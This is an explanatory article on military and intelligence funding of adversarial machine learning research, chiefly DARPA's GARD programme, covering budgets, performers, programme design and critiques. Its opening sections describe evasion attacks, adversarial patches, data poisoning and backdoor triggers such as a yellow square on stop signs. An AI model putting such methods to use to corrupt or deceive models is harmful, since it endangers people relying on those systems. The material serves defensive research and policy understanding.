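# Military and security agency funding of adversarial machine learning, including DARPA's GARD programme

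## Attacks on machine learning and how defence agencies buy research

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defences against them. A machine learning system, or model, is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers show it many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model then labels new inputs. An attacker can interfere with the training or with the inputs. A model is robust to the extent that it keeps giving correct answers despite such interference.

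Since the 2010s, American military and intelligence agencies have paid for research on adversarial machine learning. The best-known programme is Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its goal was to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack at once.

### Evasion attacks and the altered stop sign

An evasion attack changes the input to a model in use without changing the model itself. The input, called an adversarial example, is deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats a common illustration, in which a stop sign is visually altered. A human driver can still read the sign easily, but the model in a self-driving car mistakes it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, and the car would accelerate past it.

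DARPA named no study for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025) describes an experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues fooled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Fooling a classifier falls well short of fooling a car in traffic. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) doubted that the road-sign threat matters much in practice, because few people stand to make money by harming self-driving cars. That objection has less force for a defence agency, whose adversaries do not need a financial motive.

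In the research literature the attacker usually finds the alteration by optimisation. Take an input x, say an image, with the correct label y, and a model f. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is: close to zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident wrong one. The attacker looks for the altered input x′ that solves

$$\max_{x' \,:\, D(x,\,x') \,\le\, \epsilon} \; L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)$$

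Here D measures the distance between the original and the altered input, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. One common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, every pixel may shift by up to 8 levels, which a person would hardly notice.

An attacker with access to the model can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any change to the image that is too large back within the allowed limit.

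The average of this maximum over many inputs is also a common measure of a model's robustness, but it is usually impossible to compute exactly. An attack finds a bad x′, but not necessarily the worst one. A defence may therefore survive an attack because the model is robust or because the search was poor, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Limiting attackers to small changes is a simplification. Malware only has to keep working and evade the detector, so it can differ greatly from the original. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change setting "highly limited", but defend it because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST reports a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among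 them, which attackers had made with fairly crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Patches, poisoning and backdoors

The formula assumes an attacker who can edit the pixels directly. An attacker in front of a camera has to change the scene instead. An adversarial patch is a printed or rendered pattern placed in a scene to make a vision model miss, invent or misname objects. The pattern can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, because the limit is on its area, not on how much each pixel changes. In an early example of much the same principle, Sharif and colleagues printed a pair of eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition systems or pass for another person. Object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, are harder to fool. The attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes of different sizes, and the pattern has to keep working as distance,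 angle and light change.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the data used to train a model, so that the model learns errors from it. Spam filters were an early target, in 2008. A filter that trains on incoming mail also trains on messages an attacker wrote to mislead it, and these change which messages it marks as spam. Some poisoning attacks degrade a model for everyone who uses it, while others target a few chosen inputs. Developers who train large models on data from the open internet are exposed to both.

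A backdoor, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) calls a Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square onto some of the stop signs in a training set and label those pictures as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it misreads a real stop sign that has a yellow square stuck on it. This method requires control over both the training data and the later input, a combination that NIST finds in no other attack. A contractor who trains the model for a client can also plant a backdoor by tampering with the code, and a supplier can write the trigger into the model's parameters. The danger therefore grows as organisations build on models that others have trained.

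### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers, but can still use changes in those answers to estimate the gradient or trace the boundary between two labels. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

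A transfer attack requires neither inside knowledge nor queries. The attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against the substitute, and tries them on the real target. They often work, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between labels. (Some researchers do query the target in order to train the substitute, so usage is not entirely tidy.)

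Carlini and colleagues argue for testing defences against white-box attacks, even though an enemy will seldom possess a military's model and may have to rely on black-box or transfer attacks. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold. They also insist that anyone who proposes a defence state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment could disprove the claim of robustness.

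In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of a specific defence to defeat it. Some defences distort a model's gradients, which is called gradient masking, so that standard attacks fail and the defence appears strong. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the masking can find them by querying the model or using a different loss function. By February 2019, when Carlini and colleagues updated their guide, other researchers had quickly shown that most published defences rested on incorrect or incomplete tests against adaptive attacks.

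The standard defence in 2019 was adversarial training. In each round of training, the developer attacks the current version of the model, labels the resulting adversarial examples correctly and trains the model on them. The model is thus trained on the worst inputs that the developer's own attack can find. These repeated attacks slow training, and the finished model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The method also prepares the model mainly for the kind of change that the developer included. DARPA made a similar complaint about existing defences in general, saying that they protected against attacks specified in advance but failed against others. NIST still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences in 2025, alongside randomised smoothing, which evaluates the model's predictions under added noise, and formal verification, which uses heavy computation to try to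 prove properties of the model's output.

All of this assumes that someone must protect the model from an outside attacker, which is the security framing of robustness. In the alignment framing, robustness is one of the conditions AI systems must meet to pursue the goals their developers intend.

### DARPA and IARPA as buyers of research

The Department of Defense (now the Department of War) set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. DARPA runs no laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), industry carried out 62% of its research by value in fiscal 2020 and universities 18%, with government laboratories, other non-profit bodies and foreign organisations doing the rest. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026.

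IARPA is DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies and was modelled on it. The government set it up in 2007 under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (IARPA, *Our Mission*). It helps pass research results to the agencies that will use them (IARPA, *About Us*), but does not deploy technology in the field itself.

At both DARPA and IARPA, the central figure is the programme manager, a technical specialist on a limited term who conceives a programme, chooses its goals and oversees the work. In 2021 DARPA had about 100 programme managers and a budget of roughly $3 billion, or about $30 million a year each. They have unusual freedom. A manager at the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, must submit proposals to a panel of peer reviewers and generally follows its ranking, whereas a DARPA manager can choose whether to consult reviewers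 and can end a failing project quickly if the agency's leadership agrees. One person therefore largely decides what counts as success. At IARPA, the manager also develops the criteria for testing and evaluation, according to the agency's *Our Program Managers*. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, put testing at a quarter of the budget.

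An agency makes a programme public by issuing a solicitation, which describes what it wants and invites proposals. DARPA usually uses a Broad Agency Announcement, which, according to DARPA's *Contract Management*, also gives the criteria for choosing among proposals. The companies, universities and laboratories that win awards are called performers. Their work is typically divided into phases, each with its own tasks and tests. The programme manager sets milestones before the start, and a performer's progress towards them affects whether it keeps its funding.

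Agencies have other ways to buy research. In April 2026, IARPA opened five programmes through prototype agreements, which are meant to speed up awards and attract commercial firms (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). It also now runs a marketplace with a special focus on cyber and AI security. Companies can submit ideas to it at any time until July 2027. Several agencies can make awards from a single vetted submission (Host, 2026, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*).

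### Why programmes end, and what happens then

A conventional DARPA programme lasts three to five years by design. The agency funds an idea just long enough to find out whether it is feasible, and it regards the deadline as a source of urgency. Programme managers serve for about as long. When a programme ends, DARPA's *Our Research* explains, the money goes to other priorities and the staff typically move on and "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work". Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service warn that the agency loses institutional memory this way and may pay for the same work twice. Because programmes are designed to be short, the end of one is not by itself evidence that the research failed.

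Whether anyone uses the results depends on what the agencies call transition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, defines it in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) as the movement of new technology from the research environment to military users, including the offices that buy equipment. In practice, another organisation has to want the technology, take it over and pay for the remaining work, which is usually substantial. DARPA's budget covers research and early technology development but not advanced prototypes and complete systems, which the Pentagon funds under later budget categories. A technology that no single military service regards as its responsibility may find no organisation willing to take it over.

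GAO examined ten programmes in detail and found that the most important factors in a successful transition were existing demand for the technology and a link to an area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible at the outset. GAO could not determine how many of the 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014 had transitioned successfully, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and recommended that it regularly assess transition plans at its milestone reviews. The Department of Defense declined to require this, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

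## Which agencies have paid for the research, and how much

The US military funded research on adversarial machine learning before any agency had a programme devoted to it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that they could only query. They trained a substitute model on its answers and made adversarial examples against the substitute. The original classifier got 84% of them wrong. The researchers credit the US Army Research Laboratory with sponsoring the work, and one of them, Ananthram Swami, worked there.

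The laboratory paid through a 2013 agreement with a group of universities led by Pennsylvania State University. Attacks on machine learning were one of many cyber security topics the agreement covered, and they had no separate budget. This makes early military spending on the subject hard to add up, even where the researchers name their sponsor.

In February 2018, DARPA requested $9 million for fiscal 2019 to start a programme called Adversarial AI for RF (radio frequency), according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). The programme was to protect military AI from spoofing, particularly in electronic warfare, where each side tries to jam or deceive the other's radios and radars. A year later, the programme no longer appeared under the same budget project, and two other programmes accounted for that project's entire $52.2 million for fiscal 2019. DARPA may have moved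 the work elsewhere or renamed it, but it never spent the $9 million under that heading.

### GARD's budget, year by year

A budget request is weak evidence of spending. Every year DARPA sends Congress budget exhibits with a description and a sum for each unclassified programme. Each exhibit covers the previous fiscal year, the current one and the one for which DARPA is requesting money. A federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is numbered by the year in which it ends. Programmes that survive can still receive less than DARPA first requested. For fiscal 2019, DARPA requested $22 million for Explainable AI, a programme to make models give reasons for their conclusions, but the following year's exhibit gave the figure as $18.8 million.

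The figures for GARD's first years come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), and those for its last years from DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

| Fiscal year | GARD | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | nothing | the year before the programme began |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | budget for the year then under way |
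| 2020 | $17.2 million | request |
| 2024 | $10 million | request, for the year in which GARD was to wind down |
| 2025 | nothing | request |

The 2019 money was for finding out why models are vulnerable and developing ways to measure robustness. The request nearly tripled for 2020 because DARPA planned to develop defences and start work on a testbed. The agency presented GARD as an extension of its Lifelong Learning Machines programme. Once in the entry, it also calls GARD "RAIAD", presumably an earlier name.

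The three sums in the table come to $33.3 million, but they leave out fiscal 2021 to 2023, for which DARPA published the budgets in later exhibits. If each of those years fell between the $10 million of 2024 and the $17.2 million of 2020, GARD would have cost between $63 million and $85 million. This rough estimate could well be too low, because spending on DARPA programmes tends to rise after the first year and fall before the last.

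DARPA placed GARD in its basic research account, under mathematics and computer science, rather than in its cyber security project, which covered the protection of ordinary computers and networks. It requested $258.9 million for the cyber security project for fiscal 2020, 15 times its request for GARD. The classification fits the agency's emphasis, before the solicitation came out, on novel, basic research, as reported in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*. It also meant that GARD funded early-stage research on defences, with little money for fitting them to a particular weapon or sensor.

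The basic research account as a whole, Defense Research Sciences, stayed between $404 million and $449 million a year from fiscal 2019 to 2023. The request for 2024 fell to $311.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*. GARD's schedule is enough to explain its end without this cut, since its awards ran for four years and the performers started in 2020.

### The recipients

DARPA selected 17 organisations for GARD, according to an April 2020 report by the technology news site Protocol, excerpted in Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program*. Johns Hopkins University was one of them. The 2020 request averages about $1 million per organisation, though DARPA did not divide it equally and some of the 17 probably worked as subcontractors to others. Budgets of this size fund research groups and are small by the standards of military procurement.

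The best-documented award went to the University of Maryland, which received $3.1 million over four years, or about $775,000 a year (*DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies). Tom Goldstein led the project, with John Dickerson, Furong Huang, Abhinav Shrivastava and David Jacobs at Maryland and Jonathan Katz at George Mason University.

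The team planned to improve defences against evasion and poisoning attacks, and wanted some of them to come with mathematical proofs that certain attacks could not succeed. It also planned theoretical work on why models are vulnerable. Several of the systems it proposed to study, including copyright detectors and stock market bots, had no obvious military use. Goldstein said that, as far as he knew, nobody had examined the security of machine learning in those applications before. A defence agency could justify funding this work because it was basic research and because weaknesses in one kind of model often appear in others.

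Intel was the prime contractor for another team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) as its partner. Intel described the project as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar joint effort" but gave no exact sum. Jason Martin of Intel Labs led the company's work. In the first phase, the partners worked on object detectors for still images and video, using what they called spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. The general idea is that a real object fits its surroundings and persists from one video frame to the next, and an attacker who fools the detector with a pattern may not reproduce all these properties.

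Intel conceded in the same announcement that adversarial attacks were rare, but justified the research by pointing to the growing use of machine learning in vehicles and other partly autonomous systems. Intel also had a commercial interest in the research, since it sold hardware that such systems run on.

The defence research company Two Six Technologies, IBM, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research formed another group, which built the software, data and training materials that outside researchers could use to test their own defences. Google was more than a paid contractor. According to DefenseScoop, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at an online event hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that some of the new algorithms came from partnerships between DARPA-funded teams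 and Google researchers. Some of the labour behind GARD's results may therefore never have appeared in its budget.

### IARPA's programmes and DARPA's smaller ones

IARPA started two programmes in 2019. TrojAI was for detecting backdoors in trained models. Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) dealt with attacks on privacy, in which the attacker tries to learn about the training data rather than make the model give a wrong answer. These attacks include model inversion, which uses the model to reconstruct some of the data, and membership inference, which determines whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

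Model inversion threatens intelligence agencies' secrets as well as individuals' privacy. *The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, September 2019) reports a talk by Jason Matheny, the former IARPA director, who had since founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Matheny pointed out that a model trained on classified data may reveal that data. He said agencies should protect the finished model at the highest level of classification of anything used to train it. Following this advice strictly would greatly restrict who could use such a model, so a reliable defence against inversion would be very useful to the agencies.

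IARPA's spending on TrojAI and SAILS is not public. The US government publishes a single total for its national intelligence budget, with no breakdown by agency or programme. DARPA's and IARPA's spending on adversarial machine learning therefore cannot be compared using open sources, and GARD is prominent in accounts of the field partly because its budget is public.

DARPA also ran two smaller efforts alongside GARD. One, Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning (QED), announced in 2019, concerned defences that combine the answers of several models, called an ensemble. An ensemble protects against an attack only if the alteration that fools one member fails against the others, and the success of transfer attacks shows that it often fools them too. QED's researchers were to find ways to measure how much the members differ and to relate that difference to robustness.

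Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) followed in 2020. In RED, the defender already has the adversarial example, or a piece of faked media, and tries to work out which tools produced it. If attackers leave recognisable traces, investigators could group attacks by origin and perhaps identify who was behind them. GARD had no equivalent, since its purpose was to make attacks fail.

DARPA funded both QED and RED through Artificial Intelligence Exploration, a fast-track scheme for projects of about 18 months, with awards capped at $1 million each. Maryland's GARD award was more than three times that. The Pentagon's central office for research and engineering has also funded work on adversarial attacks.

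### Funders outside the United States

Britain set up a body for this kind of research later than the United States did, announcing the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million of public money. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. At the exchange rate of the time, the initial funding was a little over $10 million, about what DARPA requested for GARD's final year. The two sums are not quite comparable, because the British laboratory also studies the wider effects of AI on national security, including its use in cyber attacks, and the government hoped that industry would add to the initial funding.

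China publishes an overall defence budget without sums for individual research programmes, so there is no official figure for what its military spends on attacking or defending machine learning models. The lack of a figure is not evidence of how much or how little work is being done.

### How large a share of AI spending this was

In GARD's first full year, DARPA was spending more on other ways of making AI dependable than on GARD. The sums below come from DARPA's basic research exhibit and its matching 2019 exhibit for applied research.

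| DARPA programme | Purpose | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | models that give reasons for their conclusions | $18.8 million | $26.1 million |
| Assured Autonomy | safety guarantees for autonomous systems that learn | $17.5 million | $25.6 million |
| GARD | defences against deception | $6.1 million | $17.2 million |
| Machine Common Sense | everyday reasoning | $13.5 million | $16.8 million |
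| Learning with Less Labels | training on less labelled data | $6.3 million | $14.5 million |

Together, the requests for Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, which covered robustness in the broad sense, were three times the request for GARD, which covered robustness against an enemy. Neither of the first two programmes depended on there being an attacker. Assured Autonomy, for example, was for systems that might meet conditions unlike those of their training.

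Congress also added $40 million to these two parts of DARPA's budget for fiscal 2019 under the label "Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence", between six and seven times GARD's budget that year.

At the panel where he discussed classified models, Matheny also complained that less than one percent of the money going into AI addressed its security weaknesses, which he listed as adversarial examples, Trojans and model inversion. By Strout's account, the total covered all AI development, to which the Pentagon and private companies were both contributing more and more. Matheny thought that developers had built many current techniques "without intelligent adversaries in mind" and that repairing the damage later would cost billions. He was arguing for more spending in the field, and nobody can check his figure without a list of what he counted as security spending and as AI spending overall.

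DARPA requested $412 million for AI in fiscal 2023, out of a total request of $4.1 billion, according to C4ISRNet's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). GARD's requests for 2020 and 2024 would have been about 4% and 2% of that AI request. The years differ, so these percentages are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that DARPA gave the problem a larger share of its AI money than the field as a whole did, going by Matheny's figure.

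GARD's share depends on how AI spending is defined, though. DARPA officials say that about 70% of the agency's programmes involve AI, machine learning or autonomy, DefenseScoop reported. If those programmes took about 70% of the budget, AI spending would be nearly $3 billion a year and GARD's share would fall below 1%. Total spending on adversarial machine learning is also uncertain, because the US government publishes no figure for it across agencies, and in the same 2019 exhibits DARPA lists "robustness" among the aims of broader AI programmes without saying how much of their budgets is meant for it.

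DARPA's spending on AI did not fall when GARD ended. By its fiscal 2025 budget request, the agency had put more than $2 billion into AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. In that request, DARPA asked for no money for GARD and $310 million for AI Forward, a newer initiative to develop AI that is trustworthy and "operates reliably".

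## How DARPA defined the problem GARD was to solve

DARPA's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), published on 12 February of that year, gives the fullest account of the programme's purpose. DARPA believed that attackers were winning. Researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defences, but new defences kept leading to attacks that got round them, and the attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target. DARPA thought the field was losing confidence that defences could catch up, and mentioned theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks, the many-layered models in most advanced systems, were inevitable.

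DARPA gave two main reasons for the defenders' poor record. First, nobody had a comprehensive theory of why models are vulnerable, so defenders could not tell which weaknesses they had missed. Second, most defences, including adversarial training, worked only against particular kinds of attack. For example, a model trained to withstand slight changes to every pixel can still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. DARPA also thought researchers often tested defences with simplistic measures that had little to do with security.

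GARD therefore had three objectives: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a way to test which defence works best in a given situation with given resources. DARPA refused to fund work that was aimed solely at particular attacks or that would mainly bring gradual improvements to existing methods.

Shortly before the research began, Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, replaced Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager named in the solicitation. He said in 2023 on the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems* that his predecessor had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. By the spring of 2024 a third manager, Alvaro Velasquez, was describing GARD's aims in much the same words as the solicitation, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military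 AI* (2024).

The official aims barely changed, but the managers differed in how much they expected. At the launch, Siegelmann said that machine learning had to be "safe and incapable of being deceived", according to DARPA. Although the programme's name referred to a guarantee, Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any single defence could stay perfect forever, since none ever had in cyber security. He hoped instead that developers would share a set of tools that let them quickly adopt a new defence whenever a new attack appeared.

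### Theory, defences and separate testers

DARPA divided the work into theory (technical area 1.1, or TA1.1), defences (TA1.2) and testing (TA2). The theory teams were to develop measures of robustness, identify what makes a model vulnerable and calculate what it takes to defend one. Draper compared the goal with encryption, where engineers can say how much security a key of a given length provides. He said adversarial machine learning still had no equivalent in 2023. He also told Federal News Network that he wanted theory to deal with attacks nobody had thought of yet.

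DARPA called TA1.2 the heart of the programme. Every defence team had to protect models that process still images, using datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each team also had to protect models that process audio, video or both. Most earlier research had dealt with classifiers, which only name what is in an image, but DARPA also wanted defences for models that locate objects or predict what will happen next. Teams could work on evasion attacks, poisoning attacks or both, and they had to report where their defences failed.

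The TA2 team was to build the testbed and implement both the attacks and the existing defences that GARD's new defences had to beat. An organisation could bid for both TA2 and the research areas but could not win both, because DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. This rule addressed a known weakness of the field, where researchers usually tested their own defences, often badly.

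A separate Government Evaluator, rather than the TA2 team, would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations. DARPA did not offer this role in the solicitation. However, it promised the performers ample notice of the scenarios and invited them to discuss which ones to use. This made the tests fairer, but it also meant that teams could tune their defences to the scenarios they expected, making a good score weaker evidence that a defence was general.

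The programme was to last 48 months, with harder problems in each phase.

| Phase | Length | Sensors | What the tests would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | one source of images, audio or video | evasion and poisoning attacks on large datasets |
| 2 | 18 months | several sensors of one type, such as two cameras | black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | different types together, such as audio and video | white-box attacks, defences that adapt |

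More sensors should, in principle, help the defender. A sticker that fools one camera may fail from a second angle, and an attacker facing both a camera and a microphone has to fool both at once. In the last phase, the defended system could also respond to an attack, for example by collecting more data before deciding. Siegelmann's model for this was the immune system, which she said at the launch "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack". DARPA welcomed ideas from biology but warned that it would judge them only by how well they protected AI systems.

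DARPA's planned order of attacks is open to criticism because it left white-box attacks, which Carlini and colleagues recommended as the proper test of a defence, until the third phase. A defence could therefore do well for two and a half years before facing an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

### What DARPA excluded

The solicitation lists subjects that GARD would not fund. Surprisingly for a defence agency, DARPA excluded attacks on military or other government systems and extensions of the research to military datasets, explaining that GARD was "a basic research program" about machine learning in general. The test scenarios would not imitate any particular military system, and sensors specific to the Department of Defense were not a focus.

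This had practical advantages. DARPA expected to put no restrictions on publication, so university researchers could work on GARD much as they would on a civilian grant. Foreign organisations could also take part, and IBM's team in Ireland helped develop one of the programme's main software tools. The disadvantage was that no GARD test could show whether a weapon or surveillance system in service was vulnerable, or whether a GARD defence would protect it. Others would have to test that later, with data the performers had never seen.

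DARPA defined GARD's subject as attacks that manipulate a model's inputs to make it behave incorrectly. It therefore also excluded data theft and other attacks on privacy, which IARPA's SAILS programme addressed.

DARPA excluded ordinary noise from GARD's scope because average performance under noise is a poor predictor of performance under attack. Suppose that random interference would produce a certain harmful alteration once in a billion images. An engineer worried about dirty lenses or bad weather can safely ignore it, but an attacker can search for that alteration and use it every time. DARPA was not entirely consistent, since it also wrote in the introduction that GARD should make systems robust to the disturbances they meet in real operation.

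GARD also excluded general cyber security. An attacker who breaks into a computer can do harm whether or not it runs a machine learning model, and DARPA left this problem to other programmes. GARD dealt with weaknesses that come from the model itself. Draper pointed out to Federal News Network that these exist even in a system with no network connection, because the attack can come in through the camera. GARD presumably also excluded backdoors that a supplier writes directly into a model's parameters. It did cover backdoors that come from poisoned training data, and DARPA encouraged teams to defend against them.

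DARPA excluded game theory, models of agents and the general use of AI against an opponent, calling them broad problems better suited to other programmes. Performers could still use methods from these fields if they helped, and could study how to defend systems that make decisions with considerable autonomy. Although DARPA had described an arms race between attackers and defenders, GARD funded work on defence rather than on strategy between the two sides.

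Finally, DARPA counted detecting attacks as a useful part of a defence, because a system that detects an attack can stop accepting input from the attacker. But detection alone was not enough. For example, a drone that detects tampering with its camera image still cannot identify what is in front of it.

The solicitation's most consequential restriction was that performers had to rely on published attacks and could not develop new ones to advance their research. The TA2 team would add attacks as outside researchers published them, and could adapt them to a scenario, for instance by turning a digital attack into a physical one. DARPA gave no reason for the rule. It may have wanted to avoid funding new attacks that anyone could then read about, or to keep the money on defence.

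The rule against inventing new attacks fitted badly with what researchers had learned about testing. The strongest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat that particular defence, and a new defence has no published attack of this kind. The rule probably allowed researchers to adapt a known attack to a new defence, but not to invent one from scratch, as a real enemy could. DARPA paid for work on new attacks in a later programme, SABER.

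### Military motive, civilian material

Officials described GARD in more military terms than the solicitation did. At a March 2024 event recorded in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said that an attacker who knows the algorithm can design a sticker so that a model fails to see an object or "might misclassify that tank as a school bus". In budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon warned that deception could let adversaries take control of autonomous systems or change the conclusions of software that helps people make decisions.

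In an interview with Federal News Network about halfway through the programme, Draper called adversarial attacks "camouflage for machines" and agreed with the interviewer that they could threaten software that searches satellite images for intelligence work. An enemy could hide objects from the software or make it report objects that were not there. He conceded that few attacks on AI were known at the time and that most of those were mischief.

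But the tank example illustrated the threat and was not a GARD experiment. Turek mentioned it alongside the stop sign as one of the "classical examples", and the solicitation excluded the military data that a realistic version would need. Most of the officials' other examples were civilian. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's first public tools, it warned of attacks on self-driving cars and content recommendation software.

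Draper argued that a defence agency should care about such systems because an enemy could attack a country through them. He asked listeners to the Open Source Initiative podcast to imagine a city full of self-driving cars, which an adversary could paralyse by causing crashes, without touching a military target. He also thought Silicon Valley had neglected the problem because most of its AI was not safety-critical. Tampering with a film recommendation, for example, does little harm.

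The second argument was that better defences in commercial AI would reach the military through the products it buys. The armed forces train some of their own models, but Draper told Federal News Network that they more often acquire them from other sources. That is a good reason to publish defences, but the military benefits this way only if commercial developers adopt them.

GARD was thus largely about perception, and it was military mainly in its motive. It required work on images, audio and video, and its emphasis on physical attacks and on locating objects matched what an army would want to know, but it used the methods and data of civilian basic research. Turek told CSIS that DARPA's investments range from creating a research community in a neglected field to getting a new capability to troops as fast as possible. GARD was closer to the first, although he also said DARPA had given some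 of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's central AI office.

At the launch in 2019, DARPA called the vulnerability of machine learning an "acute safety challenge", and it repeated the phrase "safety challenge" in 2021. It meant harm caused by an attacker, such as a car speeding through a stop sign. When the Open Source Initiative interviewers asked Draper whether GARD also looked at dangerous uses of AI, he said that it dealt with adversaries who stop a system from doing what it is supposed to do. He treated where to use systems that "behave as advertised" as a separate question for regulators and policy experts.

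### The objection that real attackers work differently

Seven months before the solicitation, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had questioned whether most research on defences had much to do with security. They found well over fifty papers that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input, often an image, and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or system whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, but found no convincing example.

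Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but can crop the picture or film it off a television, because viewers don't mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

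An attacker may not need to alter the inputs to a model. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Many defences help this attacker because they make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced, a defended model was better overall than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

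They also tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, a form of adversarial training, against an attack with looser limits. The attacker could change the background without limit, provided that the digit itself stayed intact, and the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew random lines across the image, typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. In the solicitation, DARPA named the same type of defence as an example of the baseline that GARD's defences should beat.

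GARD's scenarios addressed much of this criticism. Each was to have its own threat model, with limits on both attacker and defender, and every phase was to include at least one physical test. DARPA also wanted to account for time and computing power, which earlier research had often treated as unlimited. According to Draper, academic projects before GARD had mostly assumed an insider who could edit the exact input, and GARD extended the work to stickers and poisoned data. A military enemy also has an obvious reason to attack, and the crew of Turek's tank could paint it in any pattern that didn't interfere with its use.

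But Gilmer and colleagues also wanted researchers to base their stated threat model on at least one real system, and preferably on attacks that had already happened. DARPA excluded military systems, which made this impossible for the cases that mattered most to it. Nobody in the programme had to show that an enemy would choose an adversarial patch over a simpler trick. Draper conceded to Federal News Network that no defence would help if someone chopped down the stop sign in the example. GARD was meant to deal with minor changes, such as a sticker or a spatter of paint.

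The equivalent for a tank is to throw a net over it or park it in a barn. A patch is worth using only if it can do something that a net or barn cannot, such as letting the tank drive in the open while software searches more images than analysts could check. If an analyst looks at the picture, the patch may even draw attention to the tank. The value of a patch therefore depends on how armies use their software, which cannot be determined from a scenario built from public photographs.

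The rule about published attacks made the problem worse, because it tied GARD's tests to the literature that Gilmer and colleagues were criticising. DARPA noted that researchers had not studied physical attacks extensively and had published none for audio. The TA2 team could adapt digital attacks to fill some of the gaps, but its choice of attacks still depended on what outside researchers had published.

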